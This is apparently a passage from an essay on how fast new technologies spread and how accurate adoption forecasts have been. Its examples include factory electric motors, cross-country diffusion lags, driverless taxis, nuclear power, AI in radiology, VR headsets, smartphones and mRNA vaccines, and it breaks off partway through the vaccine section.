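
In year three, a survey of a thousand people would find about eight adopters of either product, which would be consistent with a promoter's claim that both are revolutions or a skeptic's claim that both are fads. By year five the curves have separated, but a skeptic could still fit the faster one for a while with a low ceiling and a slightly higher b.

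Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, so a forecaster can start to estimate the ceiling once the yearly gains stop getting bigger. By then, half the eventual adopters have already adopted. Griliches warned in 1960 that the ceiling was "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. Much later, he noted that time in his curve was "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the formula rises simply because years pass, whatever happens to the product or its price.

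### Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity that drove factory machines. Their share was 25 percent in 1909, just over 50 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. If the ceiling was 100 percent, the logistic growth rate b was roughly 0.14 and the climb from 10 to 90 percent took about 31 years, seven times as long as for hybrid corn in Iowa.

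*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what the owners were doing in those years. In an old factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

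At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, a single large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, some factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Workers could then shut down a group that wasn't needed, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so even a large fuel saving had little effect on the total.

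The big gains came with "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 F.B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with electric drive, using the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Salesmen had persuaded many early buyers with promises of lower coal bills.

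Owners needed differently designed factories to get these gains in full. This was central to the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of the delay, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes. He argued that it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Mills can last for decades, whereas farmers buy seed every spring, so the speed of electrification depended largely on how quickly owners put up new buildings.

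Redesign was one bottleneck, and the price of electricity was another. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. A boom in new plants followed in the 1920s. Labour was also more expensive because mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

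Early motors also performed poorly. Before 1885 they usually delivered less than one horsepower, and in 1891 a large plant could still drive its machines more cheaply with steam. So a mill owner was right not to buy them for part of the period that now looks like slow adoption, much like the southern farmers before 1945.

Promoters still expected change to come too quickly. In 1904 the engineer G.S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He gave no date, but group drive remained a major method through the First World War and still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

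### Where the 45 years come from

Gradualists rely on a figure from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The paper studied 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries. It found an average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, of 45 years. A 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35, so a minority of very slow cases pulls the average up.

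They inferred when each country started using a technology from the shape of later growth in quantities such as shipping tonnage or electricity output, rather than looking up dates such as the year of its first telephone. Use of a new technology grows steeply at first and then more gently, so if a country's curve is still steep, the country probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives a start of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

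The method often fails to give a usable estimate. In the draft, 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, and another 51 were too imprecise. Comin and Hobijn based their results on the remaining 836. Including the imprecise estimates changed the results little, but the implausible ones are nearly a third of the total, so it's best to treat the lag for any single country as rough.

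The average also covers the whole world, while companies usually launch new products in rich countries. The United States and Britain adopted technologies much faster than other countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Its fitted trends imply that something invented in 1850 typically took 32 years to reach an advanced economy and 65 to reach a developing one. For an invention of 1980, they imply about 13 years for both.

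Poorer countries have therefore nearly caught up on when a technology arrives, but not on how much they use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that adoption lags had converged while intensity of use had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. For the internet, which reached the average country quickly, their figure is about 44 percent.

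The S-curve doesn't describe how intensively people use a technology well either. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that growth measured this way didn't follow the logistic formula. The formula works for the share of farmers who plant hybrid seed because that share can't exceed 100 percent, but no similar limit applies to how much electricity a household uses.

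### Is adoption speeding up?

Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner on average. In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn had emphasised a marked rise in the speed of diffusion since the Second World War. In the 2008 draft the trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption lags were already shrinking long before computers. The estimates of Fink and colleagues for individual technologies point the same way, with some exceptions:

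| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags in the third column depend on the starting dates in the second. Fink and colleagues count the internet from 1983, so a lag of six years puts the average country's start at 1989. The lag would be 20 years if counted from 1969, when the research network that grew into the internet made its first connections, and minus four if counted from 1993, when Mosaic, the first popular web browser, was released. The 1973 date for electric cars is that of a General Motors prototype, but motorists were already driving electric cars in 1900, and counting from then would add more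 than 70 years to the lag.

One of the most popular statistics about the internet comes from a careless choice of start date. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *The Internet as hyperbole*, quotes the claim that radio took 38 years to attract 50 million listeners. The usual version gives television 13 years and the internet four. Gisle Hannemyr examined the historical data in *The Internet as Hyperbole* and argued that the internet's advantage is overstated.

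The 38 years that radio is said to have taken to reach 50 million people only make sense if counted from Guglielmo Marconi's wireless experiments in the 1890s. Regular broadcasting began around 1920, and before then a family with a receiver had almost nothing to listen to. The internet's four years are counted from when the public could get online, which leaves out more than two decades of use by researchers. The 50 million threshold also makes the internet look faster, because 50 million people were about two in five Americans in 1930 but fewer than one in five in the late 1990s.

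Figures for American homes don't show adoption getting steadily faster. About 9 percent of households had a television in 1950 and about 87 percent in 1960, close to the ten-year climb in the worked example above. Home internet access came almost half a century later but spread more slowly by this measure, from about 18 percent in 1997 to about 72 percent in 2011.

New technologies also often use existing networks. Early home users reached the internet over telephone lines, usually on a computer they had bought for other reasons. The decades spent laying those lines count towards the telephone's lag, not the internet's. Smartphones had the same advantage with mobile networks.

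The effect is strongest for the newest technologies. Fink and colleagues found that lags shrank by about 0.9 percent for each later year of invention before 1990, and by 5.7 percent a year after that. But the only inventions after 1990 in their data are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and operators could often put new equipment on masts they already had. The data also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. If 4G is treated as an improved version of the 1973 mobile phone, its lag is 38 years instead of two.

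Leaving out failures distorts the comparison further. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted, so the Picturephone could not have qualified. This selection makes the average lag too short as a forecast for a new product, which may never spread. It also makes recent technologies look faster than old ones. A list of widely adopted technologies drawn up in 1899 would have omitted the electric motor, first used in a factory sixteen years earlier, and so made the inventions of the 1880s look quick to spread. A list drawn up now omits technologies that have started slowly since 2000.

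Some acceleration probably remains after all these corrections. The trend for inventions before 1990, which doesn't depend on the mobile networks, implies that lags fall by about 60 percent over a century. Slow starters are missing from the later part of that period too, so the true decline may be smaller.

### What a base rate of decades covers

Comin and Hobijn's lag runs from a technology's invention to when a country starts using it. It includes years when nobody had a product worth buying, and it leaves out the later rise in use, which took about four years for Iowa's corn and thirty for factory motors. A forecaster looking at a working product already on sale has to subtract the years since the invention and add the years the rise will take. The 45-year average doesn't supply either number.

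The average also doesn't apply to capability milestones, because every technology in these datasets already worked, at least as a prototype or early version, when the count began. A forecaster who cites 45 years to dispute a claim about what a machine will be able to do next year confuses adoption with capability, as Caplan did in his bet.

A single average is of limited use even for forecasting adoption. In the 2008 draft, the standard deviation of the lags was 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 percent. Knowing what kind of technology is spreading therefore helps much more than knowing the average for all technologies.

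Decades are a fair starting guess for how long a technology will take to spread when users have to replace expensive, long-lasting equipment and reorganise their work around it, but a poor one for a cheap product that people can try on devices they already own, as most people first did with generative AI.

The strongest case for a long delay concerns economic effects. By 1919 about half of the power driving American factory machines was electric, but over roughly the previous three decades manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than capital and labour inputs. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster.

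## Cases where the skeptics were right

Electric motors transformed American factories, but decades later than the engineers who sold them had expected. The forecasts in the four cases below were less accurate. In three of them, promoters predicted a specific quantity by a specific date, and only a small fraction had been delivered by then. In the fourth, a leading AI researcher said that people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later hospitals are short of them.

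The slower-than-hype rule held in all four cases, but it doesn't distinguish a technology that was late from one that was never going to arrive, and a skeptic may have meant either. A forecast of "not by 2020" can be confirmed when 2020 ends, but "never" can't strictly be confirmed, only disproved, so the most a scorer can do is check whether the technology is still getting closer.

### Driverless cars

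In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors he was "very confident" that Tesla would have self-driving taxis the next year. He expected more than a million on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019). Customers would lend their cars to a ride-hailing app, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the revenue. Tesla had offered "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, as the Deccan Chronicle (2019) noted, but told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

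Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, said in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) that it would add as many as 20,000 electric Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. HeraldNet gave the delivery dates as 2020 to 2022, and Jaguar Land Rover (2018) spoke of building the cars in the first two years of production. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one about every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time for charging or cleaning.

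The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already publicly disputed this kind of optimism. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of events with a "no earlier than" year beside each. He has scored it every New Year's Day since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), which makes his forecasts easier to check than those of most technology skeptics.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, serving 15 American cities and giving more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis in December, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

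| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 in late 2026 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, delivered by 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all models in late 2026 |
| Waymo, 2018 | About a million trips a day | A little over 70,000 a day in late 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city, no earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened one in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
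| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Eleven cities by April 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | 15 cities in late 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area, no earlier than 2032 | A service close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |

Brooks has also kept a list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. He judges strictly and doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it.

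That strictness also affects how Brooks scores himself. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected until 2032, but objects that the car often chooses the pickup spot and that humans are commonly believed to step in remotely "every few miles". The objection about pickup spots has some force, since his forecast did specify arbitrary locations. The one about remote help is weaker than he thought. California's regulator recorded 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars drove 33.3 million miles that quarter, or about 200 miles per stop. Even if that count leaves out help given to moving cars, customers were buying rides in cars with nobody at the wheel long before 2032, so Brooks's forecast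 was too pessimistic by about eight years.

He made a smaller error in January 2026, when he wrote that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Riders could order one in Austin that September and in Dallas by November, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

#### Why it took so long

Computers learned routine driving fairly quickly, but rare situations, such as a snowstorm or a box falling off a lorry, slowed their progress. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) attributes this explanation to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as normal technology" thesis. A single motorist may never meet a given rare situation, but Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million miles a week by November 2026, so they would meet a once-in-a-million-miles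 event about six times a week.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked busy intersections until the company paused the service. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a human before moving. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, leaving some cars waiting in the road.

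Brooks gave this reason in advance. In 2017 he wrote on his blog about the awkward situations a driverless car would face on the narrow streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He got some details wrong, since he expected freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars and marked pickup points like bus stops. But he was skeptical because such situations would be hard for the cars to handle, and that difficulty did cause much of the delay.

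#### Late, but not never

In 2023 many people thought driverless taxis had failed. A car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and California took Cruise's vehicles off the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described skeptics as "ultimately validated". General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024, but the technology had not failed. Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025 and 500,000 by late March 2026.

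Promoters are still setting dates too early. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, forecast more than a million paid weekly rides in the US by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). On 17 November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million", and the forecasting site FutureSearch judged a million by year-end highly improbable. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred the company from freeways that month because its cars had driven into work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Stumpf relays a reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If Waymo meets it, its fleet will reach the size it announced in 2018, about five years late.

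The business isn't proven yet either. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, according to Hubbard. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Driverless taxis arrived at least five years later than promised, as the skeptics expected, but those who said they would never arrive were wrong. California rides in September 2026 were up 50 percent from a year earlier. The skeptics have not yet been proved wrong about the larger original promise. As Brooks points out, people in 2017 pictured a family car that would take its owner anywhere with no one driving, and Tesla still sells its self-driving feature to car owners under a name that includes the word "Supervised".

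### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that their children would probably enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no year, so the remark can't count as a dated forecast. The commission did publish dated forecasts, including a 1962 projection of 40 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1980. The country had a little over 50 gigawatts that year, so a skeptic who discounted the projection would have been wrong.

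Success made nuclear forecasters bolder. By the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand large reactors, or roughly 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, by 2000. In 2000 the US had 104 reactors and 98 gigawatts.

Strauss had heard warnings. C. Guy Suits, the director of research at General Electric, said in 1951 that atomic power was an expensive and inconvenient way to get energy that ordinary fuels supplied more cheaply. In 1953 Hyman Rickover, the admiral who was building reactors for the navy's submarines, wrote in a memo that an "academic" reactor was simple, small, cheap and quick to build but that nobody was building it, while the "practical" reactor under construction was complicated, heavy, expensive and behind schedule. Both men said what would go wrong, but neither offered a date or a figure for 2000, so their warnings can't be scored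 on the same test as the commission's forecast.

Construction cost was a large part of why nuclear power fell short of forecasts. The 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the first estimates. Designers were scaling up quickly from small plants, regulators kept adding safety requirements, and builders often had to tear out finished work. Utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled roughly half. Orders had nearly stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the collapse.

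Suits and Rickover were right about cost, but they missed the other large part of the forecast's error, which was demand for electricity. Planners assumed that demand would keep growing by about 7 percent a year, as it had for decades. That rate would have multiplied it by six from 1973 to 2000, but it only doubled, so the country used about a third of the electricity that planners had expected. Nuclear plants supplied about 20 percent of that electricity, where planners had hoped for around half. The two shortfalls contributed similar amounts to the forecast's error. Other skeptics did question the demand assumption. The most famous was the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who argued in his 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* that demand could grow far more slowly than planners assumed.

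In late 2026 the US has about 95 reactors with just under 100 gigawatts of capacity, almost the same as in 2000. The only two large reactors that an American utility has both started and finished this century are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double their original budget. In May 2025 the Trump administration set a goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050, which would require the industry to build about three times the current capacity in 25 years.

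Skeptics were clearly right that nuclear electricity would not be nearly free by the predicted date. It still isn't, and there is little sign that it will be, because American plants became more expensive as builders gained experience. But skeptics who said reactors would never matter were wrong. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from them, mostly from plants it built within about twenty years. Engineers also made the technology work quickly. The first chain reaction surprised some eminent physicists, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened only fifteen years later, in 1957.

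### AI and radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

At the time, American doctors needed about five years of training after medical school to become radiologists. If new doctors had taken the advice, the supply of radiologists would have started to shrink around 2022.

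Hospitals mostly ignored Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in radiology in 2025, a record. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke, according to Prospect. It was also using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology.

Hinton was closer to right about the software. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. A German study followed about 460,000 women who had breast screening between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for those without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the study suggests that AI helped with this task.

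In the best-known reply, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, said that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. The first prediction has held for ten years. The second is hard to judge, because hospitals have been so short of radiologists that hardly any could do without the ones who avoid AI.

The rest of the job got in the way. A study that timed radiologists at Canadian hospitals a few years before Hinton's remark found that they spent only a little over a third of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest deciding which scan a patient needed, supervising it, talking to other doctors and teaching. Most of the approved software also looks for only one or a few problems, while a radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that is wrong and sign the report. And when each scan takes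 less time, hospitals can order more scans.

Hinton has withdrawn the advice. He said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is fair for image reading, where the skeptics were right only about the timing. But the advice was about whether to train radiologists, and on that the trend has gone the other way for a decade. Langlotz had the right reason, since he looked at what radiologists do all day. Doctors who dismissed Hinton merely because medicine is slow to change were right mostly by luck.

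### Virtual reality and the metaverse

Virtual reality headsets, which fill the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, disappointed people in the 1990s. Nintendo sold fewer than 800,000 of its Virtual Boy consoles in 1995 and 1996 before it discontinued them. Interest returned when Facebook paid about $2 billion for the headset maker Oculus in 2014.

In January 2016, Goldman Sachs projected that virtual reality and augmented reality, which overlays images on the real world, would be a market of $80 billion a year by 2025, or $23 billion if adoption went badly. In March 2017, the research firm IDC forecast that makers would ship 99.4 million virtual and augmented reality headsets in 2021. In October 2021, Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook "Meta" and said he hoped that the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within ten years. A few months later,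 Gartner, the firm behind the Hype Cycle, predicted that a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026.

IDC later counted 11.2 million headsets shipped in 2021, about a ninth of its forecast, in a year when the pandemic kept people at home. Shipments fell the next year. Meta has sold most of the headsets. Its VR and glasses division took in only about $2.2 billion in 2025 and lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025.

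Gartner's forecast has also failed, by almost any definition of the metaverse. It predicted that a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, would visit daily. Counting every player on Roblox, a gaming platform full of user-made worlds, adds only about 150 million people a day, and most of them play on phones rather than headsets.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, made the most useful skeptical argument in 2018, after he had left Facebook. He wrote that no existing VR headset would reach the mainstream even if it were free, because most people would stop using it within weeks or months. Many others blamed the price or waited for a cheaper model. Meta tested that explanation at great expense by selling the Quest 2 for $299 in 2020. It sold millions, but Meta then had trouble getting buyers to keep using it. Luckey had correctly identified the bottleneck as how often people came back.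 Other skeptics predicted failure because VR had flopped in the 1990s. They reached the same conclusion, but their argument was weaker because it would also have wrongly predicted failure for video calling, which flopped in the 1990s too.

In early 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the staff of its Reality Labs division and moved more of its money to smart glasses, which look like ordinary spectacles with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant. People bought several million pairs in 2025. The glasses may turn out to be what people wanted from wearable computers, but they don't display a virtual world.

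Skeptics of headsets were right about the timing of every forecast that has come due, though Zuckerberg's forecast of a billion people has until 2031. So far, the evidence also favors their doubts that headsets will ever be widely adopted. Headset shipments peaked in 2021 and the largest investor has turned to something else, while driverless rides are growing each year. Headsets do have a lasting place in games and in training people such as surgeons and pilots, so "never" was too strong if it meant that nobody would use them.

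### What held all four back

All four technologies worked as their promoters had demonstrated. The reactor made electricity, the software found the tumour, and the headset amazed people at trade shows. In October 2015 one of Google's cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else aboard. The obstacles were things demonstrations leave out, such as rare events over a million miles of driving, the cost of building a fiftieth plant, the two thirds of a radiologist's day spent away from the screen, and whether people still used a headset in their second month of owning it.

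Safety was part of the problem in three of the four cases, because an error involving a car, a reactor or a scan can kill someone, and that makes regulators cautious. Virtual reality stalled without that obstacle, so regulation can't explain all four.

The skeptics who named the right obstacle had mostly worked in the field themselves. Rickover built reactors, Luckey built headsets, Brooks built robots and Langlotz read scans. But people remember these skeptics because they were right, and plenty of experienced insiders have been confidently wrong about other technologies. Still, forecasters can check whether a specific obstacle is shrinking, which they can't do with a general doubt. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. American reactor builders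 have shown no similar improvement in their costs.

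## Cases where the skeptics were wrong: smartphones, mRNA vaccines and the nuclear chain reaction

Forecasters can be too skeptical when they expect an obstacle to remain and it disappears. In 2007, executives at Microsoft and BlackBerry judged the iPhone by how phones had sold until then. In 2020, many experts judged how quickly a Covid-19 vaccine could be developed by how long earlier vaccines had taken. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, judged the prospects for atomic power by the best method then available for splitting atoms. They were mostly right about the past. These cases were chosen because the skeptics were wrong, so they show how the slower-than-hype rule can fail but not how often.

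### Mobile phones and smartphones

Forecasters underestimated ordinary mobile phones before they underestimated smartphones. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, compared forecasts from the trade press of 1991 and 1992 with actual subscriber numbers a few years later. One consultancy had expected GSM, the new digital standard, to have 1.9 million European subscribers by 1995, but it had more than 7 million by the middle of that year. Three others had forecast between 11.5 and 20 million mobile subscribers of any kind in Europe by 2000, but Europe already had more than 19 million by mid-1995.

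Motorola made mobile phones and so had an incentive to exaggerate, but it forecast only 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000, and the actual number was more than 700 million. Anyone who had discounted that forecast on principle would have been even further off. Another forecaster had expected the market to grow by 15 percent a year, which would have multiplied it by about 1.7 over four years. Between 1991 and 1995 it grew by 48.8 percent a year, to nearly five times its original size.

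Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it that June. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, aimed to sell 10 million in 2008, or about 1 percent of all phones sold worldwide. In February 2007 Jim Balsillie, who helped run the company behind the BlackBerry, said that calling the iPhone a "sea-change" for his business was an overstatement, according to Fortune (2017). David Haskin of Computerworld was among those who had doubts that spring, according to Fortune (2008). He expected "unspectacular" sales once the early excitement passed, and thought the phone might become Apple's next Newton, a handheld organiser that the company had dropped in 1998.

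Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in late April 2007, when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting significant market share. Gruber (2007), who writes a blog about Apple, quoted his reasoning. The iPhone cost $500 even with a subsidy, and Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, whereas Ballmer wanted Microsoft's software in 60 to 80 percent of them. Ballmer also mocked the phone for lacking a keyboard, which he thought business customers would want, and noted that Apple was "selling zero phones a year", as TechRadar quotes him.

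None of these skeptics gave a date, but a forecast that something had "no chance" of happening would be wrong if it happened in any year, and Ballmer's 2 to 3 percent can be checked against each year's sales. In the table, the worldwide totals come from Gartner, the iPhone sales from Apple, and the ownership figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), using the last survey in each year.

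| Year | Smartphones sold worldwide (millions) | Share of all mobile phones sold | iPhones sold (millions) | Apple's share of all mobile phones sold | US adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 | 11% | 4 | 0.3% | no survey |
| 2008 | 139 | 11% | 14 | 1.1% | no survey |
| 2009 | 172 | 14% | 25 | 2.1% | no survey |
| 2010 | 297 | 19% | 47 | 3.0% | no survey |
| 2011 | 472 | 27% | 93 | 5.2% | 35% |
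| 2012 | 680 | 39% | 136 | 7.8% | 45% |
| 2013 | 968 | 54% | 153 | 8.5% | 58% |
| 2014 | 1,245 | 66% | 193 | 10% | 59% |
| 2015 | 1,424 | 74% | 232 | 12% | 69% |

Apple beat Jobs's target for 2008 by more than a third, so the rule failed even against the promoter's own schedule. Ballmer's forecast still looked right for years before it failed, because Apple's share of all phones sold stayed at or below 3 percent through 2010. Balsillie's skepticism also looked justified while BlackBerry shipments kept rising. They reached about 52 million phones in the year to February 2011, then collapsed.

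There were earlier signs in the United States, where the phone went on sale first. The iPhone outsold Windows Mobile phones there in the third quarter of 2007, its first full quarter, according to Park (2007), in *In your face Steve Ballmer*. By September 2025, iPhones made up 58 percent of the American smartphone market, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How Many Americans Own A Smartphone?*

Ballmer was right that most phones would run software licensed to many manufacturers, but that software was Google's Android, not Microsoft's. By 2014 Android ran on about 80 percent of the smartphones sold worldwide.

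#### What the phone skeptics missed

Most of what a smartphone needed already existed. In September 2007, 76 percent of American adults had a mobile phone, according to Pew, so they had a number, a monthly bill and a shop where they bought phones. Carriers had also built faster data networks that few customers were using. And because most Americans bought phones on two-year contracts, a large part of the country chose a new phone every year, whereas factory owners had kept their shafts and belts for decades.

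Ballmer treated the price as fixed, although Gruber had already pointed out that $499 and $599 were only the prices of the original models. In July 2008 Apple released a new iPhone for $199, because AT&T, the only American carrier that sold it, paid part of the price and recovered the money through the monthly bill. The old phone had cost $399 by then, and its plan started at about $60 a month, for a total of $1,839 over two years. The new phone's plan started at about $70 a month, for a total of $1,879. Buyers paid $40 more overall but $200 less in the shop, and sales rose from 0.7 million in the quarter before the change to 6.9 million in the quarter after.

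Apple also opened its App Store that month, which let other companies write software for the phone. The iPhone that people judged in April 2007 had no outside apps.

#### What was slow about phones

Most of the years of slow smartphone adoption came before the skeptics made their forecasts. IBM's Simon, a phone with a touchscreen, a calendar and email, went on sale in 1994 for $899 with a contract. Its battery lasted about an hour in use, and it sold only about 50,000 units in its six months on the market. Palm's Pilot organiser of 1996 sold in the millions, but its owners carried it alongside a phone. In 2007, smartphones still made up only 11 percent of phones sold worldwide, so a forecaster who said in 1994 that they would take more than a decade to matter would have been right.

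Even after 2007, smartphones didn't spread especially fast. Fitting Griliches's logistic curve to Pew's ownership figures for May 2011 (35 percent) and November 2016 (77 percent), with a ceiling of 91 percent, gives a growth rate, b, of about 0.4 per year. At that rate, ownership takes about 11 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, roughly as long as television took. Most people replaced their phones every two years or so, so waiting to replace an old phone can't have been the main thing slowing adoption. The monthly cost probably mattered more. In 2026, 80 percent of adults in households earning under $30,000 had a smartphone, compared with 98 percent in those earning $100,000 or more. Age mattered too, since only 79 percent of people over 65 had one.

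The skeptics of 2007 were therefore not far wrong about how fast smartphones would spread, but they were wrong about the ceiling on adoption. Early sales can't reveal that ceiling, as the two hypothetical products with ceilings of 8 and 80 percent showed.

### mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for one protein of a virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it.

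In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease official, estimated that a vaccine against the new coronavirus would take at least 12 to 18 months. Many specialists thought he and other officials were too optimistic.

Skeptics of a fast Covid-19 vaccine had a strong record to cite. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, took four years. Its inventor isolated the virus in 1963, according to The New York Times' *Can a Vaccine for Covid-19 Be Developed in Record Time?* (2020), and regulators licensed the vaccine in 1967. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* listed development times of 15 years for the vaccines against rotavirus and HPV and 28 years for influenza.

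On 10 April 2020, *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020) quoted the vaccine researcher Peter Hotez as saying that even 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented". Akpan added that the technology behind one leading candidate, from Moderna, was nearly 30 years old and had never produced a working vaccine for any human disease.

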